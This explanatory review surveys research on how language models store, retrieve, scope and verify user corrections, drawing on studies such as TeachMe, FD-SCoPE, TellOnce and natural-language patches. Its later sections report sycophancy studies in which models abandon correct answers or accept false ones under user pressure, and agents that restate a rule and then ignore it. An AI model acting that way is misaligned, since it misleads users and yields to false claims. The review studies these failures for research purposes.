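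On OBQA, teaching corrected 74 of the 500 answers, but the net gain of 22 implies that it also spoiled about 52. The researchers examined 50 of the corrected answers and judged that about three quarters came from good reasoning. In 56% of the 50, TeachMe used the core fact or another relevant one. In another 20%, it used only a remotely related fact, and counting these as good reasoning is generous. In the remaining 24%, it retrieved an irrelevant sentence and reached the right answer through an incoherent argument.

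The real users worked with harder material. The researchers chose 31 questions about five core facts, 20 of which TeachMe got wrong. Users corrected one failed question for each fact, which took them 19 minutes on average, and the other 26 questions served as the test. Across all eight users, 41 answers changed from wrong to right and 7 from right to wrong. About 32% of the wrong answers changed, compared with 9% of the right ones, so TeachMe was not simply reversing its answers whenever it was given a new sentence. About 80% of the improvements came from good premises. But the users all worked at the researchers' own institute, and five facts are too few to show much about other subjects.

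A stored correction can spoil an answer that was right. Before teaching, for example, TeachMe correctly answered that salmon use gills to breathe in water. After teaching, it retrieved a user's irrelevant sentence about animals navigating by magnetic patterns, which changed the scores enough that it chose "penguins" instead. *Instruction Retrieval at Inference Time for Small Language Models* (Alkiek, Jurgens and Vydiswaran, 2026) measured the same kind of harm with notes written by a stronger model instead of users. The notes closest to each medical question raised small models' average accuracy from 64.3% to 74.9%, while notes chosen at random lowered it by 2 points.

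### Why stored corrections failed to help

Dalvi Mishra and colleagues also examined 50 questions that TeachMe still got wrong after simulated teaching:

| Cause | Share of failures |
|---|---|
| The memory contained the right fact, but the search did not find it | 54% |
| The memory did not contain the right fact | 24% |
| The model had the fact but reasoned badly | 12% |
| The model reasoned well, but another answer scored higher | 10% |

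Finding the correction was therefore a bigger problem than reasoning with it. A search for shared words can find "A mammal has a belly button" when someone asks about a whale's belly button, but it may miss it if the question says "navel". In a separate check, the search put the right fact among its first five results for only 51% of questions. Current search methods that compare meanings would probably do better.

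The test questions were new, but they often relied on the same core facts as the teaching questions. OBQA's makers had divided its questions at random, so some facts appeared in both sets. QuaRTz's makers had kept the facts in the two sets separate, so Dalvi Mishra and colleagues divided the questions again to make facts recur. This was reasonable, since a correction about magnets can't help with a question about photosynthesis. But the overlap means the experiments measure how well TeachMe reuses a fact in a new question.

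To reuse a fact, the model usually has to combine it with information it already has, such as what a pan is made of. TeachMe therefore supports the original idea from 2020, with storage and retrieval added. It provides much less evidence about whether separate corrections combine. Suppose one user teaches TeachMe that a penny is made of copper while asking about its colour, and another teaches it that magnets cannot attract copper while asking about a pan. Answering whether a magnet can attract a penny would then require both facts, which come from different conversations. The experiments did not separate out questions of this kind.

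### Turning corrections into programs

A system can avoid some reasoning failures by turning corrections into code. *Answering clinicians' questions over trial evidence tables with verifiable, feedback-driven language models* (Roy Choudhury, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system, FD-SCoPE, which answers questions about a table of 159 records of cancer-drug trials. Some questions are about a value that the table does not contain, such as the protein that a drug targets. When an expert corrects these values, a language model writes a short program that reproduces the corrections. If there are enough different values, the system holds some back and keeps the program only if it reproduces those too. The system then runs the program for later questions of the same kind.

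The researchers used reference answers to simulate users' corrections on 299 questions, and these corrections produced 24 programs. On 1,201 other questions, the system's F1 score, which combines the share of returned values that are correct with the share of correct values that are returned, rose from 77.9% to 84.9%. The gains were largest for values within free text, such as dosing schedules, where the score rose from 21% to 93%.

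The programs did more than memorise corrected values. In a second experiment, the corrections covered only half of the trials, and accuracy on values from the other half still rose from 84.1% to 90.5%.

Before the corrections, FD-SCoPE correctly answered all 17 questions about anti-VEGF agents, drugs that act against the growth of blood vessels. Afterwards, it reused a rule learned for a neighbouring kind of question, and its score on these questions fell to 5.9%, equivalent to one right answer. Because 17 questions are a small part of the test, this failure only reduced the overall gain from about 8.3 points to 7. A system that reuses corrections therefore also has to decide where each one applies, and Roy Choudhury and colleagues want an expert to approve every learned rule.

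In this test, too, the system had already received corrections on the same kinds of question, because the researchers divided the questions within each of 31 kinds. Each answer used at most one learned program, so the test didn't require combining them. No clinician used the system in the study, so it doesn't show how much work real corrections would take.

### From a better step to a better result

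A correction can improve a model's next step without improving the outcome of a long task. In *Guessing Without Momentum*, Aioanei, Lehmann and Vahdati (2026) found this with a Qwen model playing ARC-AGI-3, a set of games in which the player must discover the rules and the goal. They returned to five points where the model had misread or wrongly compared evidence it already had. They asked for new replies in three ways: with the request unchanged, with general advice to check the evidence, and with a note stating the missed fact.

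With the note, 54 of 80 replies took the same next step as a successful play, compared with 18 of 80 with the advice and 41 of 160 with no help. The model could use a fact it was given, but telling it to check did not lead it to find that fact. Alkiek and colleagues report a similar difference for their medical notes. Background facts in the notes corrected a small model's answers to questions it always got wrong, while procedures and warnings helped only on questions where its answers varied between attempts. A user who knows what the model has missed should probably state it instead of asking the model to look again.

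Aioanei and colleagues then tested a wider package in whole games. It combined such notes with test actions, reports on failing code and a way for the model to request a reset. The average score was 19.19 over 975 plays with the package and 18.84 over 975 plays without it. The standard error of the difference was 0.67, so the true effect could be anything from a loss of about 1 point to a gain of 1.7. The package may have helped a little, but far less than the results for single steps would suggest. A note that fixes one mistake in a long game still leaves many other places to go wrong.

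Adding text can also lower performance. When the researchers put automatic summaries of the game in every turn, the model completed 41–43 levels in a run of ten games, compared with 45 without them. The summaries left less room for the model's own history.

In another experiment, the researchers restarted failed plays from chosen points without giving the model any help, and it completed the level in 19 of 40 attempts. A model that succeeds after a user corrects it might therefore have succeeded on a second attempt anyway. A fair test of corrections also has to let the model try again without the correction.

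### Corrections in current assistants

Some assistants avoid the search problem by including all stored corrections in every prompt. *Generative AI Steering and Human Authoring* (2026) describes one for academic literature. When a user edits a summary, the assistant stores the new text and its source, and adds them to every later prompt in that workspace. It also instructs the model to use the corrected wording exactly. This suits a small project, but the prompt grows with every edit. Repeating a sentence exactly is also a much simpler task than working out its consequences.

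Agents do not always follow a correction, even when it is in their prompt. Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *TellOnce*, collected corrections that one user made to coding agents over about two months, such as to clean up temporary files before finishing. They then gave six models 19 new tasks to which such preferences applied, without restating them in the task.

| What the agent had | Preferences followed |
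|---|---|
| The task alone | 31.6% |
| Past corrections retrieved by Mem0, a widely used memory system | 42.5% |
| All the user's rules as text | 55.0% |
| Only the relevant rules as text | 54.0% |
| The relevant rules with explicit criteria, and checks on whether the agent met them | 70.1% |

So agents with Mem0 still violated 57.5% of the preferences. Even agents given exactly the relevant rules failed to follow almost half of them, so perfect retrieval would not have solved the problem. Some repeated a rule in their plans and then did not carry it out.

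The researchers' own system, TellOnce, turns corrections into rules and, where possible, checks the agent's work against them. In a larger test with simulated users, they stopped all learning before giving the agents new tasks. With GPT-5.6 Luna on one benchmark, agents violated a preference in 83.1% of rounds with Mem0 and 34.7% with TellOnce. Agents that received the relevant TellOnce rules only as text did so in 49.8% of rounds, so the checks substantially reduced violations.

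These corrections mostly concern how an agent should behave, and following them seldom requires further knowledge. It's also easy to check whether an agent has deleted its temporary files, whereas checking whether a model has drawn the right conclusions from a rule about mammals requires knowing which animals are mammals.

In *Learning on the Job* (2026), agents with fixed weights received feedback on their work and saved it as rules of the form "when this happens, do that". Compared with agents that got no feedback, they succeeded 2.6 times as often with Mistral Large and 1.6 times as often with Claude Sonnet 5. But the feedback was always accurate, and most tasks depended on one rule specific to that task.

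### Lessons that agents write for themselves

Agents can also learn without a user. *CLIN* (2023), an early example from the Allen Institute, saved lessons from its attempts at tasks in a simulated science world. These lessons raised its first-attempt performance on new tasks by 13 points.

More recent results are less encouraging when the lessons come from mistakes. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Agents Can Repair Failures but Struggle to Generalize from Them*, had agents write lessons only from tasks they had failed. The lessons helped the agents complete some of those tasks on a second attempt but rarely helped with unseen tasks.

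Many of the lessons were wrong. In one case, an agent turned "go back before a new search" into a rule to always go back from a results page. But even when the researchers kept only lessons they had checked by hand, in four of five set-ups the scores on unseen tasks were no better than without lessons. The correct lessons were too closely tied to the tasks they came from. Lessons from successful attempts transferred better, perhaps because a success shows how a whole sequence of actions fits together. A user's correction has an advantage here because a person who knows the subject can state the rule in general terms.

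### When a question needs several stored items

The clearest evidence on combining stored facts comes from MemoryAgentBench, a benchmark introduced in *Evaluating Memory in LLM Agents via Incremental Multi-Turn Interactions* (2025). One part gives a model a long list of statements, where later ones replace earlier ones. Some questions need one current fact, and others need a chain of them. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) ran 800 of these questions in *Bookkeeping, Composition, or Unreachable Gold?*. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which read the whole list, correctly answered 90% of the single-fact questions and 60% of the questions that needed a chain. An agent that used GPT-4o-mini and retrieved parts of the list scored 62.8% and 8.5%.

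Part of the gap comes from faults in the benchmark. In one list, a later statement replaces New Delhi with Grosseto as the capital of India, but the answer key still expects New Delhi. Pakhomov and Nijkamp found 67 questions whose expected answer cannot be reached from the newest statements, and 60 of these were chains. On the chains that a simple program could solve by always using the newest statement, Gemini answered 74.4% correctly and the retrieval agent answered 11.7% correctly.

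Failed retrieval does not explain all of the agent's errors. It had retrieved every statement that the program used for 496 questions, including single-fact ones, but answered only 262 of them correctly. Compounding errors would account for much of the gap. If the agent gets each fact right 62.8% of the time, it would get a chain of four right about 16% of the time. Newer models would probably do better, but a good score on single corrections is a poor predictor of how well a system combines them.

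Outdated statements also cause errors if they stay in memory. *When Retrieval Is Not Enough* (2026) tested a model with the full list in its prompt. The model correctly answered all 26 questions about facts that had never changed, but only 11 of 74 about facts with an older, conflicting value. Stored conclusions can become outdated too. TeachMe saves its premises and answer once a user accepts them, so a later correction to a premise could leave the old answer in memory. *When Does a Memory Descendant Need Repair?* (2026) lists the options for such a system, including deleting every conclusion that depended on the corrected fact and working those conclusions out again.

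Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested combinations of practical lessons in *EmbodiedCLBench*. Agents in a simulated home first did basic tasks, such as putting a cup on a table. They then attempted longer tasks that combined two to four kinds of basic task, such as tidying a room by shelving a book, closing a cabinet and switching off a lamp. Without lessons, the agents completed 3–12% of the longer tasks. With records or summaries of two related basic tasks, they completed 16–52%.

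A further experiment weakens this evidence that agents combine lessons. A single lesson raised success from 8–10% to 28–40%, but adding up to five more brought no consistent improvement. If the agents had been combining lessons, a second one on another part of the task should have helped. The lessons also led the agents to choose fewer impossible actions, so the agents may mainly have learned how the simulation works, which one example was enough to teach.

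Stored code may combine more easily than stored advice. In *Persistent Memory and Iterative Improvement in an LLM Agent for Chinese-Character Drawing*, Wu and You (2026) had Claude Opus 4.7 write programs that draw characters. It drew 135 radicals, the parts that make up characters, and then 533 whole characters. After a person graded each batch, a second agent updated the memory. Across all items, written notes raised success from 32.8% to 37.4%. A memory that also contained reusable drawing functions reached 35.6%, a gain over no memory that could be due to chance. On the last and hardest 300 characters, success was 22.0% with the functions, 16.7% with notes alone and 15.0% with no memory. Wu and You call the functions' advantage on these characters suggestive, and it comes from one model and one unusual task.

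Xu, Dai and Zhang (2026), in *Contextual Agentic Memory is a Memo, Not True Memory*, explain mathematically why a memory of examples might cope badly with new combinations. Suppose that a subject has k concepts and each question combines two of them, so that there are N = k(k − 1)/2 possible pairs. A memory holds worked examples of n pairs, which the system always answers correctly. On all other pairs, its accuracy is at most a, whatever it retrieves. Its overall accuracy is then at most

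n/N + (1 − n/N) × a

To reach a target accuracy t, which is higher than a, it must therefore store at least

n = N × (t − a) / (1 − a)

Ten concepts form 45 pairs. A system that gets 60% of new pairs right needs examples of 34 of the 45 to reach 90% overall. With a hundred concepts, it needs examples of 3,713 of the 4,950 pairs. Training the weights can take far fewer examples if all the pairs follow a simple rule.

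The argument depends on the limit a. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the result no longer applies if a model can already combine new pairs well enough from what is in its prompt. The result also may not apply to users' corrections, because a rule about mammals gives the model information about every mammal, not just an example of one pair, and so could raise a itself.

Training might raise it as well. *MemComposer* (2026) describes a system that learns through RL to assemble stored memories for each new task. On simulated retail, airline and telecoms tasks, an agent using Qwen3-4B succeeded 50.8% of the time with this system, 44.9% with the best other memory method and 33.5% with no memory. These averages show that learning to select and arrange memories helps. They don't show how many of the tasks needed more than one memory, so we can't tell from them how much of the gain comes from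 combining memories.

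## How does a system decide where a correction applies and whether to believe it?

A system that has found a stored correction still has to decide whether it applies to the current question. The cancer-drug system got this wrong when it reused a rule on a neighbouring kind of question. A correction's scope is the set of inputs it should apply to, and users rarely spell it out. *Fixing Model Bugs with Natural Language Patches* (Murty, Manning and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a user who explains that "bomb" is a compliment but is thinking only of food. A model that judges whether reviews are positive should apply this correction to "The tacos were the bomb", but not to a review that mentions police discovering a bomb in the building. A program that replaces "bomb" with "good" everywhere would misread the second review. A model fine-tuned on new examples could learn the same shortcut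 if most of them used the word as slang.

### A condition and a consequence

Murty and colleagues have developers write each correction as a condition and a consequence, such as "If food is described as bomb, then food is good". They call this a patch. Their system adds two trained parts to T5-large, a language model from 2019. The gate estimates the probability g(x, c) that the condition c holds for the input x. The interpreter reads the input together with the consequence q and produces new probabilities for the answer, I(x, q). The system then mixes these with the original model's probabilities, f(x):

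Fix(f, x) = g(x, c) · I(x, q) + (1 − g(x, c)) · f(x)

The table works through this with invented numbers.

| | "The tacos were the bomb" | "The authorities found a bomb in the restaurant" |
|---|---|---|
| Original model's probability of "positive" | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Interpreter's probability, given that food is good | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| Gate's probability that the condition holds | 0.90 | 0.02 |
| Result | 0.90 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.30 = 0.885 | 0.02 × 0.60 + 0.98 × 0.10 = 0.11 |

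In the second column, the interpreter is badly wrong, but this does little harm because the gate gives it almost no weight. Other patches give the answer directly, as in "If review gives 1 or 2 stars, then label is negative", so they need only the gate.

The gate often has to use implicit knowledge. The patch mentions food and the review mentions tacos, so the gate must connect the two, just as RoBERTa had to connect whales with mammals. Deciding where a correction applies can therefore fail for the same reason as applying it.

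### Training that makes the correction necessary

Murty and colleagues trained both parts on patches and short reviews generated from templates. With ordinary words, the model could have answered without using the patches, since it already treated "greasy" as a criticism. They therefore replaced key words with nonsense such as "wug" and "zubin", whose meaning changed from one example to the next, so only the patch indicated whether "wug" food was good or bad. They also kept the consequence from giving away the answer, for instance by pairing a patch stating that the food is good with a negative review that complains about the service. On tests that required information from the patch, accuracy was 70.6% with the nonsense words and 55.6% without them.

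In controlled tests, the researchers compared the system with a T5 model that had the patch in its prompt. One patch was an instruction to label reviews negative if they called the food weird. It should affect "The pizza at the restaurant was weird", but not "The waiter was weird" or "The tacos were not weird".

| Test on restaurant reviews | Patch in the prompt | Gate and interpreter |
|---|---|---|
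| Patch names the answer and applies: correct answers | 68.7% | 100% |
| Patch names the answer but should change nothing: predictions unchanged | 63.8% | 100% |
| Patch explains a word and applies: correct answers | 64.3% | 100% |
| Patch explains a word but should change nothing: predictions unchanged | 85.4% | 100% |

The model with the patch in its prompt had not been trained to use patches, so these results show the value of such training more than a weakness of prompts in general. A current instruction-following model would probably do better. The perfect scores come from simple sentences. On a harder task, judging from a text whether two people are married, the system got only 47.2% right when a patch applied, compared with 13.9% for the prompted model.

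### Patches on real text

Murty and colleagues read 10–20 of the model's errors on each type of real review and wrote a few patches. Accuracy rose from 93.1% to 94.5% on reviews that mention stars, from 89.1% to 93.2% on reviews with slang such as "bomb", and from 89.6% to 90.1% on clothing reviews. With the slang patches, the system was still right on all 67 test sentences that used the same words literally. When the patches were put in the prompt instead, accuracy on those sentences fell to 70.1%.

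The researchers then fine-tuned the original model on labelled examples to see how many it needed to match the patches. The model needed more than 100 for the star reviews and for the marriage task. For the slang reviews, 16 were enough, but further fine-tuning made the model worse at literal uses. The comparison somewhat favours patches because it doesn't count the errors that the researchers read before writing the patches.

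The gate was much less reliable on real text about marriages. Seven patches together raised the F1 score from 65.5 to 72.9, but six of the seven lowered it when used alone. When the system changed an answer, the condition of the chosen patch held in only 43% of cases. The patches worked better together because the system uses only the one with the highest gate score, so a better match often overrode a poor one. Deleting one patch can therefore change answers that seemed unrelated to it.

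A system that uses a single patch cannot combine several. Murty and colleagues point out that theirs could not join the fact that caviar is a food to a rule about overpowering caviar. They also expect it to do poorly on new types of patch, such as one that requires counting. The question about a third blowhole requires both counting and two statements from the user, so this design cannot handle it.

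### Stored facts that turn up in the wrong place

Many current assistants put everything they have stored about a user into each prompt and leave the model, rather than a separate filter, to work out what is relevant. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 200 questions for which some of the stored facts were irrelevant. Such facts distorted the median model's answers in 53% of cases. For example, facts about a user's education affected answers about health.

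Such failures are probably less common in ordinary use, because the researchers searched for cases that made models fail. The stored items were also personal facts and preferences rather than corrections. Still, the results suggest that ignoring irrelevant facts and using relevant ones are different abilities. GPT-5.2 was best at ignoring irrelevant facts, while Claude Opus 4.5 was best at using stored facts on 100 questions that needed them.

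### When the user is wrong

A system can get the scope of a correction right and still be misled because the correction is false. The RoBERTa model that counted false band members is an early example. Dutta, Patil and Bajaj (2026), in *Knowledge After Collapse*, studied what happens when a user insists on a false answer. They used only questions that a model had answered correctly in two wordings. For example, Llama 3.2 with 3 billion weights correctly answered that Archduke Franz Ferdinand was assassinated in Sarajevo, and the user then suggested Belgrade. Over four turns, the user contradicted the model, asserted the false answer confidently, repeated it, and appealed to an authority, and the model gave in.

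Eight small models with up to 9 billion weights accepted the false answer in 52–96% of such cases. Six larger models, with 20–120 billion weights, did so in 4–22%, though on a different set of questions. Because the four kinds of pressure always built on one another, these rates do not separate the effect of repetition from that of authority. In a separate test with a single contradiction, twelve alternative wordings lowered the rate of accepting the false answer by an average of 13–29 percentage points, depending on the model.

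The models still had the correct answer. When Dutta and colleagues asked Llama again in the same conversation, it was right in 16 of 46 cases. When they replaced the earlier conversation with just the question and a neutral reply, it was right in 42. Starting a fresh conversation therefore usually restores the correct answer, but a correction memory would bring the false statement back.

More capable models can also give in, and to much less pressure. *Certainty robustness* (2026) tested several models from 2025 by replying "You are wrong!" to their answers, both right and wrong. The table gives the results, with one entry (GPT-5.2's corrected answers) calculated from the others.

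| Model | Right at first | Right answers abandoned | Wrong answers corrected | Right afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 169 | 14 | 11 | 166 |
| GPT-5.2 | 133 | 30 | 11 | 114 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 131 | 93 | 11 | 49 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 73 | 14 | 18 | 77 |

One such test is not enough to rank models. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, put moral questions to eleven models and then either stated the opposite opinion or only mildly challenged the answer. How easily a model gave way to one was almost unrelated to how easily it gave way to the other. An opposite opinion raised GPT-5 mini's switching rate by 38 points, and a mild challenge by only 5. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the increases were 13 and 22 points.

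Huang and Zhang also used arithmetic questions, where they could check who was right. When challenged, Claude Sonnet 4.6 often redid the calculation in writing and then usually reached the correct answer, whether or not its first answer was right. Haiku 4.5 mostly switched without showing any work. When the user stated the opposite answer, Haiku gave up right answers more often than wrong ones. Sonnet's approach is better because it treats the objection as a reason to check, but a model can't use calculation to check a fact such as whether mammals have belly buttons.

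### When the user is right

Models also reject true corrections. In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) tested four models with 3–8 billion weights by giving them evidence for the right answer after a wrong one. On average, the models corrected 54–64% of their mistakes when the evidence came as a reference note, but only 40–56% when the same text came as the user's opinion.

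Some of these failures may be due to unclear evidence rather than resistance. The models corrected no more than 17% of their errors on a set of questions about common misconceptions, for which the researchers took the notes from Wikipedia pages. The effect of the source is clearer on a fact-checking dataset, where the models corrected 80–87% of errors with a reference note and 46–66% with the same text from a user. Yet when a user simply proposed a wrong answer on that dataset, the two Llama models abandoned over 90% of their right answers. An unsupported false claim changed their answers more readily than true evidence did, perhaps because the claim named an answer and the evidence required interpretation.

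A model's existing knowledge gives it some protection against statements that contradict it. In one test in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026), a Llama model followed such statements 83% of the time on questions it had originally got wrong, but 57% of the time on those it had got right. The model might resist correction just as much on a mistake it had read many times in training.

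### Why the two aims conflict

When a user disagrees with a model's answer, the model usually has only the user's statement and can't tell directly whether it is true. Training the model to change its answers more readily can therefore make it accept more false corrections as well as more true ones. Counting changed answers does not separate the two. *FIGS* (2026) examined 40 changes that another benchmark had flagged as giving way to the user and found that 9 were valid corrections. *HealthContradict* (2025) separates them on medical questions by measuring how often wrong answers stay wrong when the prompt contains correct information and how often right answers become wrong when it contains false information.

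Ma and colleagues trained models to resist unsupported pressure. On the fact-checking dataset, this reduced the share of right answers that Llama 3.1 abandoned by 33 points, but it also reduced the share of errors that the model corrected by about 50 points. Training to accept evidence had the opposite effect on mathematics questions, raising the share of errors that Llama corrected by 15 points and the share of right answers that it abandoned by 12 points. Training on both kinds of example worked better, but the two abilities still did not improve together in 7 of 16 combinations of model and dataset. *Resist and Update* (2026) reports that a model trained only to resist pressure did so every time, even with unfamiliar wordings, but changed its answer in response to evidence only 1% of the time.

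Part of the conflict may come from giving models too few tokens to reason. Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, challenged models with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?". When Qwen3-4B could write only 96 tokens in reply, it corrected 12% of its wrong answers and abandoned 8% of its right ones. With 1,024 tokens, it corrected 43% and abandoned 14%, and the challenge raised its overall accuracy by 5.7 points. Lee tested only models with up to 8 billion weights, and the challenge contained no false facts.

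Whether a challenge helps depends on how often the model was right beforehand. If a is the share of challenged answers that were right, c the share of wrong answers that the model corrects, and k the share of right answers that it abandons, then accuracy changes by

(1 − a) × c − a × k

The challenge helps if the model's accuracy, a, is less than c / (c + k). Qwen3-4B with long replies had an accuracy of 66%, below its threshold of 76%.

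Lee challenged every answer, but users mostly object when they think the model is wrong. Suppose one model accepts 80% of true corrections and 50% of false ones, while a more cautious model accepts 40% and 5%. If users are right 90% of the time, the first model gains a net 67 right answers per hundred corrections and the cautious one gains about 36. If users are right only 30% of the time, the first loses 11 and the cautious one gains about 9. A company whose experts supply the corrections could therefore reasonably choose a model that accepts them more readily than a public website's model should. Storing corrections strengthens the case for caution, because a false one can also make later answers wrong.

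Some models distinguish true corrections from false ones better than others. In tests with images, reported in *Geometric Parrots* (2026), Gemini 3.8 Flash gave in to false claims least often but also accepted the fewest corrections. Grok 4.6 gave in about as rarely and accepted many more corrections.

### Checking corrections before using them

Talmor and colleagues called for monitoring and curation but did not describe how to do them. They did advise against relying on such systems for medical advice, given their accuracy at the time.

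A simple automatic check is to ask the model the question again in a fresh conversation, away from the user's influence. Whenever a model changed its answer, Dutta and colleagues asked the question in two wordings, each in a fresh conversation, and accepted the result only if the two answers agreed. False answers that persisted fell from 2 in 200 to none, but true corrections that worked also fell, from 163 in 200 to none. The fresh conversations left out the correction as well as the pressure, so the model had only its existing knowledge, which couldn't confirm a fact it didn't contain.

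The model's own confidence is little help either. In another of their experiments, two small models reported at least 80% confidence in 123 of the 124 false answers they gave under pressure.

A system could instead require a source for each correction, but the model would then have to compare the correction with its source. Dutta and colleagues gave three small models a false correction along with a verified passage that contained the truth. The models answered correctly in only 24 of 115 cases. A separate program or a person may have to make the comparison, much as the cancer-drug system's developers want an expert to approve each rule.

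Murty and colleagues' patches are easier to manage than facts trained into the weights. Developers can test each new patch on a fixed set of inputs, including some that it should not affect, and delete it without retraining if it causes errors. They could also keep a separate library for each user. Each correction would then affect only the person who supplied it, which would limit the harm from false corrections but also prevent true ones from helping anyone else.

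### Two corrections that contradict each other

Suppose one user adds the patch "If food is described as bomb, then food is good" and another adds a patch with the same condition but concludes that the food is bad. In the design by Murty and colleagues, the gate scores only the condition, so the two patches tie. If the users word their conditions differently, a small difference in the gate's scores determines which patch the system uses. Which patch is true doesn't matter in either case. Murty and colleagues did not test contradictory patches, but this follows from how the system chooses.

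A system could always prefer the newest correction. This works when the world has changed, such as when a country gets a new prime minister, but it also lets a false correction replace an earlier true one. The earlier test with outdated statements in the prompt showed that models do not reliably follow this rule even when they should.

Some corrections only appear to conflict. "A mammal gives birth to live young" is a useful general rule, and "A platypus lays eggs" is an exception to it. A question about a platypus meets the conditions of both statements, so a good gate would give both a high score. The system should use the narrower statement, but it needs the fact that a platypus is a kind of mammal to identify which one is narrower.

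When two corrections really conflict, their scope doesn't determine which is right. A system that stored the author, date and source of each correction could at least show the user both corrections and where they came from.
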